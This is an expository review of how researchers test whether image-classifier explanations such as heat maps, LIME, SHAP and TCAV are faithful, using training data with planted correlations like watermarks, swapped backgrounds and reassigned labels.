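# Testing the faithfulness of visual explanations with planted correlations in training data

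## Visual explanations, faithfulness and planted correlations

A visual explanation is any output offered as the reason for an image model's decision. It can be a heat map laid over the image, a mask, a score for a concept such as "stripes", an altered copy of the image, or a sentence. Developers and auditors use these explanations to find out whether a classifier (a model that sorts images into classes) has learned its task or relies on a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link between an image feature and the label that has no meaningful connection to the task. This only works if the explanation is faithful, meaning it matches what the model relied on. Faithfulness is hard to check on ordinary data because nobody knows what the model relied on. Researchers therefore alter the training set so that a mark, background or attribute they choose predicts the label, which lets them work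 out in advance what a faithful explanation should show.

### Snow and a watermark

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

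Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same images with the regions that LIME, the paper's explanation method, had picked out. After that, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The test was small and had no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without the explanations, so part of the shift may come from repeating the questions, though the increase from 12 to 25 is large.

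*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older technique built on statistics of local image patches. Both classifiers did well on horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The network's heat map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heat map marked mostly the lower left corner, which held a tag giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag. Nobody had planted this correlation. The dataset's makers had crawled the pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither organisers nor participants noticed the problem for many years.

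Lapuschkin and colleagues also checked the heat map's result by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the Fisher vector model's decision considerably but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Deep networks can also be affected. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports high relevance on the watermark for VGG16, another deep network trained on the same benchmark. That paper uses the heat map itself as confirmation, but whether a heat map can confirm that a model relies on the watermark still needs to be tested.

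### The explanation methods

Most of the methods in this literature are feature attributions: they give each pixel or region a score for its importance to the model's output. The plainest is the gradient. Take the model's score S for a class and compute, for every pixel of the image x, how much S would change if that pixel changed slightly (∂S/∂x). *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this to deep image classifiers and described the highlighted areas as "discriminative with respect to the given class", a phrase that leaves open whether the areas matter to the model or merely carry information about the class. Several methods build on the gradient or on a similar backward pass through the network:

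- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times over, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages them.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x₀, often plain black, and moves in small steps to the real one. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies by the difference: (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x dα. A pixel equal to the baseline therefore scores zero whatever the model does with it.
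- Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the backward pass goes through a ReLU, the common network unit that outputs only positive values.
- Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer, where the image survives only as a coarse grid, so its maps are blurry patches.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse heat maps, splits the class score among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions, back to the pixels. The pixel scores add up to the model's output.

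LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's internals. LIME divides the image into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels), greys out random subsets, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, whose weights serve as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no set of patches can explain a model that calls every sepia-toned picture "retro". SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory to credit each feature with its average contribution over all the combinations of other features it could join.

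Concept methods and training-example ranking are two further types that do not score pixels. TCAV, a concept method, takes a concept the user defines with example images, finds the matching direction in the network's internal activations, and measures how often a step in that direction raises the class score. Training-example ranking orders the training images by their estimated influence on the model's result for one test image, often using influence functions.

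### Faithfulness, plausibility and two notions of ground truth

The Fisher vector heat map correctly placed the evidence for a horse in a line of text in the corner, absurd as that looks. A map that outlined the horse would have satisfied most viewers but misled them. Plausibility is agreement with what a person would expect or accept, and it is separate from faithfulness. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, note that an object's edges can look good in a map but have nothing to do with the prediction.

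In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained model and its training labels. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps. Guided Backprop's maps did not change. When they trained networks on shuffled labels, Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit. A simple edge detector, which involves no model, produced pictures very similar to some of the explanations. The gradient and Grad-CAM did respond to the changes. Passing these tests does not establish that a map is faithful, however, because a map can depend on the model and still mark the wrong pixels.

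*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates a ground truth about the process that generated the data (which features are responsible for the label) from a ground truth about the model (which features influence its prediction, spurious or not). Faithfulness here always refers to the model. In the horse photographs, the tag was a discriminative feature, one that carries information about which class an image belongs to. Any model could have learned it, but only one of Lapuschkin's two models used it. A heat map that marked the tag for the other model would have been unfaithful, even though the tag did help distinguish the classes in the dataset. Marking a feature as important when the model does not rely on it is a false alarm.

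### Why deleting pixels does not settle the matter

An obvious test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the model's score falls. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that this test can fail even for the logical function OR. If a model outputs 1 when at least one of two features is present, and both are, deleting either one alone leaves the output at 1.

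| Feature A | Feature B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 |
| deleted | present | 1 |
| present | deleted | 1 |
| deleted | deleted | 0 |

When two features, A and B, are redundant, the order in which they are deleted determines which one gets credit. If A is deleted first, the output doesn't change, so the test counts A as useless and gives B all the credit when B is deleted next. Deleting B first gives the credit to A instead. A watermark printed in two corners of a photograph could behave this way. *TempShap* (2026) measures the effect in time series rather than images. When the inputs included two equally noisy copies of one signal, removing features one at a time credited the pair with about half of its joint value. The discrepancy disappeared when the planted correlation was only 0.20.

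Deletion also produces images unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the blanked images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images and only a small part from lost information. The same effect can make an importance ranking look worse than random. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, give an example from program code rather than images. Deleting the 20% of the input that the gradient ranked highest cut the model's score by 72.33%, while deleting a random 20% cut it by 88.13%.

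Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute an explanation for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with a constant, train new networks on the modified images and measure their accuracy. A better explanation should make accuracy fall further. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random rankings on this measure, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did much better.

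Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the network, but the network being tested is then no longer the one the explanation described. In the simplest case, given by Zhou and colleagues, a model uses only feature A and the explanation correctly reports A, but after A is removed, a new model reaches the same accuracy with feature B. ROAR then rejects a correct explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and propose deleting different amounts of the input, so that a sudden drop in accuracy reveals the redundant set.

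Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), identify another information leak in ROAR. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixels first, so pixels with negative scores, which count against the predicted class, stay in the picture. These pixels often lie on the object, and the new network learns from them. They prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain on those, which tests whether the explanation found features the model uses rather than whether it found every informative feature.

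Song, Cha and Seo (2023) present the most damaging evidence against ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They deleted half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, choosing the pixels without using a model. Retrained accuracy was 70.99% when they deleted scattered random pixels but 28.15% when they deleted one random rectangle. ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so by this measure the rectangle is a far better explanation. The researchers then blurred the maps from ordinary explanation methods. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model.

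Their formal counterexample shows why. The label equals the first of two pixels, and the second is noise. A map that correctly highlights whichever pixel the model uses will sometimes highlight the noise. A map that always highlights the first pixel contains no information about any model but scores better, because deleting that pixel always removes all information about the label. ROAR therefore favors maps that reflect the data, which is the first of Miró-Nicolau's two notions, while faithfulness requires the second. DiffROAR, a later variant that compares the top-ranked pixels with the bottom-ranked ones, keeps the retraining step.

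### Planting the answer in advance

Planted correlations avoid both problems because the test images resemble the training images and the experimenters test the same model they explain. The method has four steps.

1. Plant a feature. The experimenters add a mark, background or attribute to images so that it predicts the label. In one design from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, it is a hospital tag on the hand radiographs of all children who have not reached puberty.
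2. Train a model on this manipulated dataset in the usual way. Some designs first reassign labels at random, so that the original image content stops being a reliable guide.
3. Run a reliance check, a test of whether the model really uses the planted feature that makes no use of the explanation. A common one adds the mark to images of other classes and counts how many predictions switch.
4. Compare the explanation with the ground-truth region, the pixels that a faithful explanation should mark.

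A model may not use a planted feature, so the reliance check matters. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dog-versus-bird dataset whose backgrounds matched the labels perfectly and whose makers had treated the background as the only correct answer. A network trained on it reached high accuracy from the background alone, and also from the animal alone. Zhou and colleagues also include in the ground-truth region every place where a mark could have been. If one class has a watermark at the top edge and the other at the bottom, a model may classify images by whether the top one is absent, and a faithful map would then mark an empty strip.

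The husky experiment had the first three steps, but used the students' reactions in place of the fourth. It also lacked a second model that did not rely on the planted feature. Without one, an explanation method that marks snow in every picture, whatever the model, would appear to succeed.

### Three scores for the comparison

Zhou and colleagues write the share of attribution inside a region as Attr%. It is the sum of the absolute scores of the pixels in the region divided by the sum over the whole image. If the model relies on nothing outside the region, the share should be close to 1. The share has to be compared with the region's size, because a random map puts about 40% of its attribution in a region that covers 40% of the image. An 800-pixel tag covers 1.6% of a 224 × 224 image, so a map that puts 30% of its attribution on the tag does about 19 times better than chance, but still puts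 most of its attribution elsewhere.

Intersection over union requires a yes-or-no map. The experimenter picks a threshold, keeps the pixels that score above it, and divides the number of pixels in both the kept set and the reference region by the number in at least one of them. If the kept set contains the whole 800-pixel tag and 800 other pixels, the score is 0.5. The score depends on the threshold, and the choice of reference region determines what it measures. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses regions that people annotated, so its scores measure plausibility, which the paper calls "alignment". The same formula measures faithfulness if the reference region was planted and the model passed the reliance check.

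The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch for brightness, contrast and structure, and gives 1 for identical pictures. It can compare a heat map with the ground-truth region or with another model's heat map. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high; two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. Low values are harder to interpret than high ones, since the two maps may mark different features or may just be noisy. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated random noise is enough to push the SSIM of two attribution maps towards its minimum, and uses this to explain why some noisy gradient-based methods had done so well in tests that reward a low score.

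## Captions written on photographs and objects pasted onto backgrounds

Three early experiments used planted captions, pasted objects and swapped backgrounds. Their results conflict on which explanation methods work, partly because the experiments used different ways of establishing what the network relied on.

### Captions that are sometimes wrong

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV and tested it on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written along the bottom. They trained four networks, each on captions with a different noise level p. At p = 0, every cab carried the word "cab". At p = 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead, and at p = 1, all the captions were random.

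The reliance check used test images with the captions removed. Accuracy should then drop for a network that had learned to read the words and stay about the same for one that had learned what the objects look like. On cabs, accuracy stayed high at every noise level, even for the network whose training captions had always been right, so the captions hardly mattered. On cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, so the networks had used the caption when it was reliable and the cucumber when it wasn't.

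TCAV fits a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for a concept's examples from those for random images. The concept's direction is the unit vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. If f(x) is the layer's activation for image x and h turns activations into the class score, the sensitivity is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of images yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with new random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. For the caption concept, they used images with the caption intact and all other pixels shuffled.

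The scores agreed with the reliance check. The image concept scored high for cabs at all noise levels, and for cucumbers it rose as the captions got worse. This is good evidence for TCAV, with two reservations. The score counts only the sign of S(x), so a concept can score 1 whether its effect on the output is small or large. And in the reliance check, high accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify from the picture alone, but it may still use the caption when there is one.

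Kim and colleagues then asked 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to read heat maps from the same experiment. They used only the networks trained at p = 0 and p = 1, and made the maps with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker saw maps from one network, four images at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to that network. The workers correctly identified which mattered more to the network 52% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps led them to the correct answer, the other method's maps did not.

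The most worrying result is that workers saw no clear difference in importance between caption and picture for cabs at p = 1, where the captions were random and could not help the network classify anything. Either the maps wrongly highlighted the caption or the workers read too much into a few bright letters. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers did not measure how much attribution fell on the caption's pixels. They also tested only the maps on the workers and checked the TCAV scores themselves, so the two methods were not compared on equal terms.

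### BAM: the same image, two networks

Yang and Kim replaced the human judges with measurements. Their benchmark, BAM, consists of 100,000 images made by cutting objects out of one photograph collection and pasting them at random places onto scenes from another. There are ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for every pairing. Each image has two correct labels. The researchers trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed either the object or the scene from the image.

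| Network trained on | Whole image | Object removed | Scene replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object labels | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene labels | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues object that images with parts removed are unlike the training data. This is a fair objection to the two low figures, but it does not apply to the high ones. The design also supports the conclusion independently, since every object appears equally often in every scene, so using the dog would not help the scene network classify the scene.

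Unlike the husky experiment, this arrangement includes a second model for which the same pixels matter much less. Yang and Kim deliberately limit their claim to this difference. It is possible to know that one network gives more weight to a dog than another does, even though nobody knows exactly how much weight either gives it.

They also built a graded version with a real planted correlation. They trained ten scene networks, the first with dogs pasted into every bamboo forest image, the second with dogs in all images of bamboo forest and one other class, and so on up to all ten classes. The dog is thus a perfect sign of bamboo forest for the first network and becomes less informative with each added class, until it is useless for the tenth. To measure reliance on the dog, they compared accuracy on bamboo forests with and without it. Removing the dog lowered the first network's accuracy from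 97% to 78%, so even the network for which the dog was most informative got most bamboo forests right without it. The drop stayed between 14 and 21 percentage points up to six classes and then practically vanished, so the grading is closer to an on-off switch than to the smooth scale its design suggests.

BAM's three scores all start from the average attribution inside the object's region, after scaling each map to run from 0 to 1:

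- The model contrast score (MCS) is the region's average attribution for the network that needs the object minus its average for the network that doesn't. Higher is better.
- The input dependence rate (IDR) uses the scene network alone. It is the percentage of images in which the region gets less attribution when the object covers it than when the original scene shows. An object the network has learned to ignore should matter less than the piece of bedroom it hides, so the remaining percentage is a false-alarm rate. Random regions give about 50%.
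- The input independence rate (IIR) needs no special dataset. The researchers start with a patch of dog pixels and adjust it until adding it to an image barely changes the network's outputs, though it still looks like a dog. IIR is the percentage of images in which adding the patch changes the region's attribution by less than 10%.

TCAV had the best contrast score, followed closely by Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad came third. Guided Backprop drew the dog's edges whichever network it was explaining. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both IDR and IIR. On IIR, most of the other methods gave the useless dog much more attribution in over 80% of images. Integrated Gradients probably does this because its formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a conspicuous patch can change the map even if the output stays the same.

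The scores have to be read together, because a map that never changed would get a perfect IIR but an MCS of zero. The plain gradient tends toward this pattern, with high IIR and IDR but low MCS. Grad-CAM is the only method that did well on all three. TCAV describes a whole class rather than a single image, so IDR and IIR do not apply to it.

### Birds in the sky, dogs in the bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a single small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. They cut the animals out of their photographs and created a perfect correlation by putting every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. To check whether the network relied on the backgrounds, they showed it skies and bamboo forests with no animals. It classified 97% of these correctly, the same accuracy as with the animals present.

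The researchers compared each method's heat maps with two reference masks. The plain mask assigns all importance to the background and none to the animal. The weighted mask multiplies the plain mask by the map that the same method produces for the empty background. They measured similarity with SSIM over 190 images. These are the results for some of the 15 methods:

| Method | SSIM with plain mask | SSIM with weighted mask |
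|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the background as the cause. The high scores in the weighted column are weak evidence for this, because that column compares each method partly with itself. VarGrad scores highest there but almost lowest against the plain mask. This suggests that its maps for a background are similar with and without an animal, but gives little indication of whether either map is right. Guided Backprop also scores 0.82, although the same paper finds its maps insensitive to the weights in a network's upper layers. The plain column is the more independent test, and most of its values are only moderate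 on the scale used in the 2022 radiograph study.

The comparison also lacks a counterpart to BAM's second network. The paper does not score the maps of a normally trained bird-and-dog network against the same masks, so the table does not show how much of the agreement would remain if the network ignored the background.

The researchers also briefly tested TCAV and the use of influence functions to rank training examples. TCAV's ranking of the background concept suggested that it could expose the correlation. The influence-function rankings suggested the same, since on average across 50 test inputs, 91% of the top-ranked 1% of training images were "spurious" ones. The researchers don't report what percentage would be expected by chance, and they call for much more testing of both methods.

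### Testers who saw the problem and did not act on it

The same paper tested whether people could use the maps to reject a bad model. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and the heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

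One of the five models had learned ten dog breeds from images in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, blue sky for Chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees. The researchers tested it on images with the same backgrounds, so testers had little reason to suspect a problem from the predicted breeds and had to rely on the heat maps.

| Heat map shown | Mean rating, normal model | Mean rating, background-trained model |
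|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps lowered the ratings considerably, though some testers still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the flawed model got a slightly higher mean rating than the sound one. Integrated Gradients also had the best SSIM with the plain mask of all the methods in the two-class experiment, so a decent similarity score evidently does not guarantee a map that people can use.

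For every type of map, most testers of the background-trained model said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but they did not treat this as disqualifying. They firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like, and that results might differ on a less familiar task. Ribeiro's husky study had a more encouraging result, but those students were looking at one obvious background and had been asked what the classifier was using.

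### When either cue is enough

Zhou and colleagues found that either the background or the animal alone was enough for high accuracy on the bird-and-dog dataset. A map that marks the dog may therefore be faithful, but the SSIM comparison would penalise it.

The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds does not rule this out, because it shows only that the background is sufficient, just as the caption-free test showed that the picture of a cab was sufficient. Finding out which cue is stronger requires images in which the two conflict, such as a bird in a bamboo forest. The 2020 paper reports accuracy for empty backgrounds and for matching pairs, neither of which contains such a conflict. Even if a conflict test identified the stronger cue, the weaker one might still contribute to the score in ordinary images.

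The mask is also an imperfect reference, because a background with a dog-shaped hole in it still contains the outline of a dog. A network that relied on this outline would be using the animal, but part of the evidence would lie in pixels that the mask counts as background. This problem does not affect the 97% figure, because the empty skies and forests in that test had no holes.

Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to BAM's planted dogs, that a scene network could always rely on the scene, however well the dog predicts the label. The objection is weaker here because the 19-point drop for bamboo forests is some evidence that the network did use the dog, and Yang and Kim need only the difference between networks, not an exact share. Still, a cue that looks easy to the experimenter may not be the one a network learns. Zhou and colleagues address this by reassigning the labels at random.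 Two recent synthetic datasets instead vary how informative the background is while holding everything else fixed, or make it uninformative altogether.

### Traffic signs with matching and random surroundings

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, rendered six datasets of German traffic signs, each with 82 classes and about 90,000 images. In three of them, every sign appears where the traffic code makes it most likely, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings are random. Each group has one dataset in which the camera faces the sign directly, one in which its angle varies moderately and one in which it varies a lot. The images come from a rendering pipeline that Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) had compared with a real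 traffic-sign benchmark in *Synset Signset Germany*, so they are more lifelike than images of dogs pasted onto backgrounds.

The planted correlation is deliberately weak. A town or countryside background narrows down the 82 classes but cannot identify one, so the problem with the birds and dogs does not arise in the same form.

The researchers checked whether the networks relied on the surroundings by testing each one on both matching and random surroundings. Of the four combinations of training and test data, training on matching surroundings and testing on random ones gave the lowest accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons. Networks trained on matching surroundings were also consistently more accurate than the others on matching test images (p = 0.0001). The effect is real but tiny. With a frontal camera, the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network, fell from 99.89% on matching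 surroundings to 99.80% on random ones when it was trained on matching surroundings, and from 99.88% to 99.83% when it was trained on random ones.

To score the heat maps, Sielemann and colleagues computed the share of positive attribution that lies on the sign. A lower share means more attention to the background. With the frontal camera, the averages were:

| Network | SHAP, random surroundings | SHAP, matching surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, matching surroundings |
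|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

Across all camera settings, training on matching surroundings lowered the share of attribution on the sign in 15 of 18 comparisons, so the maps mostly changed in the right direction. But a single value isn't enough to tell whether the network learned a spurious correlation, because the values also depend on the attribution method. For ConvNeXt-Tiny trained on random surroundings, SHAP puts 36% of the attribution off the sign and Grad-CAM puts 18%. This gap is larger than any difference SHAP found between matching and random surroundings. Camera variation had no clear effect.

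The shape of the signs affected SHAP's attribution more than the surroundings did. When the researchers trained networks on only round, only triangular or only rectangular signs, the share of attribution on the sign rose by 0.027 to 0.080, whereas matching surroundings had lowered it by at most 0.026. Shape probably matters because a network sorting signs of several shapes has to find the edge between sign and background, which makes pixels just outside the sign useful. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to separate instead of 82, so shape may not account for the whole difference. Attribution on the background may correctly show that the network uses those pixels, even without a spurious correlation.

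### Shapes hidden in a crowd

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) evaluated the metrics used to grade class activation maps, the family of heat maps that includes Grad-CAM. They drew circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Colour, size, rotation and position were random, and all six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the background did not indicate the class.

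Domeniconi and colleagues argue that their networks must use the shape, because the background cannot predict the class and the networks reach about 99% accuracy. They did not test this by altering images. The argument is strong, since there are six classes and the test set has new backgrounds. It is slightly weaker for the empty shapes, because the crowd visible inside an empty circle helps distinguish it from a filled one. The argument also identifies only the region that contains the evidence, not which part of that region the network uses. A network might identify a square from one corner, and a map marking just that corner would match the full reference shape poorly.

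The researchers compared maps from ten attribution methods with the true shapes, then tested which metrics, computed without access to those shapes, agreed best with the results of that comparison. Average Drop, a widely used metric that keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and measures how much confidence the network loses, agreed least. This is unsurprising, because a map that highlights the entire image gets a perfect Average Drop. The paper's own metric, ARCC, agreed best. It combines a pixel-removal test with measures of how compact a map is and how stable it remains when recomputed on the masked image.

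A more basic limit of the dataset for detecting spurious correlations is that the shape is both the object a person would point to and the only thing the network can use. A plausible explanation is therefore also a faithful one, and a method that always marked the shape would score very well.

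## Bird photographs with reassigned labels

If an animal and its background both predict the label, nobody can know in advance which of them a faithful heat map should mark. Zhou and colleagues raised this objection to the dataset of birds in the sky and dogs in bamboo, and they avoid the problem by changing the labels as well as the images. Once the labels no longer match the birds, a network that still scores well must be using the artifact the researchers added.

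### A cap on accuracy without the artifact

The procedure takes photographs of two kinds of bird and keeps each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A classifier that identifies every bird correctly should then match the new labels in a share r of cases, and one that always gives the opposite answer should match them in a share 1 − r. A classifier that uses only the original photograph therefore has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 70% at r = 0.7 and 50%, or chance, at r = 0.5. With more than two classes, a table lists the probability that each original class receives each new label, and the limit is the largest entry.

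The researchers then alter each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive, whichever bird it shows. A network that detects the watermark can reach 100% accuracy. An expected accuracy above the cap proves that the network uses the watermark, without the need to test it on images with parts cut out.

A real test set is finite, so a network could exceed the cap by luck. With N test images and a cap of p*, the probability of reaching accuracy p or higher without the artifact is at most

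Σ C(N, n) · (p*)ⁿ · (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from n = pN to N.

The bird experiments use 200 test images per pair of species. At r = 0.5, an accuracy of 95% means at least 190 correct answers. The probability of getting at least 190 heads in 200 fair coin tosses is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

The proof gets weaker as r approaches 1. At r = 0.9, a classifier that recognises every bird and ignores the watermark has about a 0.8% chance of reaching 95% accuracy. At r = 1, the same classifier can reach 100%, so high accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier uses the watermark.

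### The joint effective region

Zhou and colleagues define an artifact's effective region as the set of pixels it changes. If q(m, x) is image x after manipulation m, the effective region contains every pixel i for which q(m, x)ᵢ differs from xᵢ. The ground-truth region is the joint effective region, which is the union of these regions over all manipulations in the dataset, including those used for other classes.

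The union is needed because a network can use the absence of a mark. For example, positive images might have a watermark along the top edge and negative images one along the bottom edge. If the network uses only the top edge, a faithful map for a negative image puts its attribution on the empty top strip. Attr%, the share of attribution inside the region, is then 0 if the region covers only the bottom watermark and 1 if it covers both strips.

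Using the joint region keeps faithful maps from being rejected, but some unfaithful ones can pass. A map that marked the bottom strip would also score 1, even though this network ignores that strip.

### Eight species and five artifacts

To find species that a network easily confuses, the researchers trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, on an existing collection of bird images. They picked the four pairs of species it confused most and downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. Even with the true labels, a ResNet-34 trained on all eight species classified only 40 of 100 fish crows correctly and misclassified 37 as common ravens.

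They designed five artifacts that could plausibly get into a dataset by accident:

| Artifact | Region it can change | Range in the visibility test |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Dimming | A central circle | Brightness at the centre lowered by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Hue shift | A vertical stripe | Hue shifted by 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
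| Noise | A vertical stripe | 2% to 10% of pixels replaced with random colours |
| Watermark | A rectangle | "IMG" and four random digits in a font of 7 to 15 pixels |

The watermark appears at a random place within its rectangle, and the whole rectangle counts as the effective region.

The five attribution methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The SHAP variant was GradientSHAP, an approximation that uses the network's gradients, so its results may not apply to variants that use only the network's inputs and outputs.

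### How much attribution fell on the artifact

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with a random artifact. They set r = 0.5 and added the artifact only to positive images. Seventy percent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and the researchers scored only those networks' maps.

Since the original photographs carry no information about the new labels, the researchers expected an Attr% close to 1 whatever the size of the region. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A random map would get 40%, so SHAP was roughly halfway between chance and a perfect score. Its success depended strongly on the type of artifact.

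The maps often marked a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark as an object and outputs "negative" by default if it finds none. LIME has a further difficulty because it greys out patches, which can hide a watermark but cannot create one. The map for a negative image may therefore mislead readers about why the network classified it as negative.

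The problem of meaningful absence also occurs outside images. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of small networks with known mechanisms, includes a test for it. The paper gives the example of a heart rate of zero, which matters a great deal to a diagnosis, but methods that multiply by the input value may give it a score of zero.

The researchers ran two further tests of whether the maps respond to changes in the network or the artifact. In one, they computed maps at intermediate stages of training. At r = 0.5, any real gain over 50% accuracy must come from the artifact, so its share of the attribution should rise with accuracy. This trend was most consistent for SHAP on watermarks and was slight or noisy for the other methods and artifacts.

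In the other experiment, they trained 100 more networks in groups of five, keeping the artifact's type and region fixed within a group while varying its visibility. If the networks rely on the artifact equally, its visibility should ideally not affect the maps' scores. SHAP marked watermarks better when the font was larger, and no other combination showed a consistent upward trend. A flat trend would be fine if the scores stayed near 1, but they did not reliably do so. Faint artifacts matter most in practice because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, people are more likely to notice conspicuous ones by looking at the data.

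Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before examining the network they care about. They would train another network that is certain to use a known feature, then check that their explanation method marks that feature. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the results vary so much by artifact that a successful dry run with a watermark gives little assurance that the method would also mark a hue shift.

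### Is all attribution outside the region wrong?

Zhou and colleagues treat attribution outside the joint effective region as misleading. This criterion is probably too strict for some artifacts, because a network may need the surrounding pixels to detect that a region has changed.

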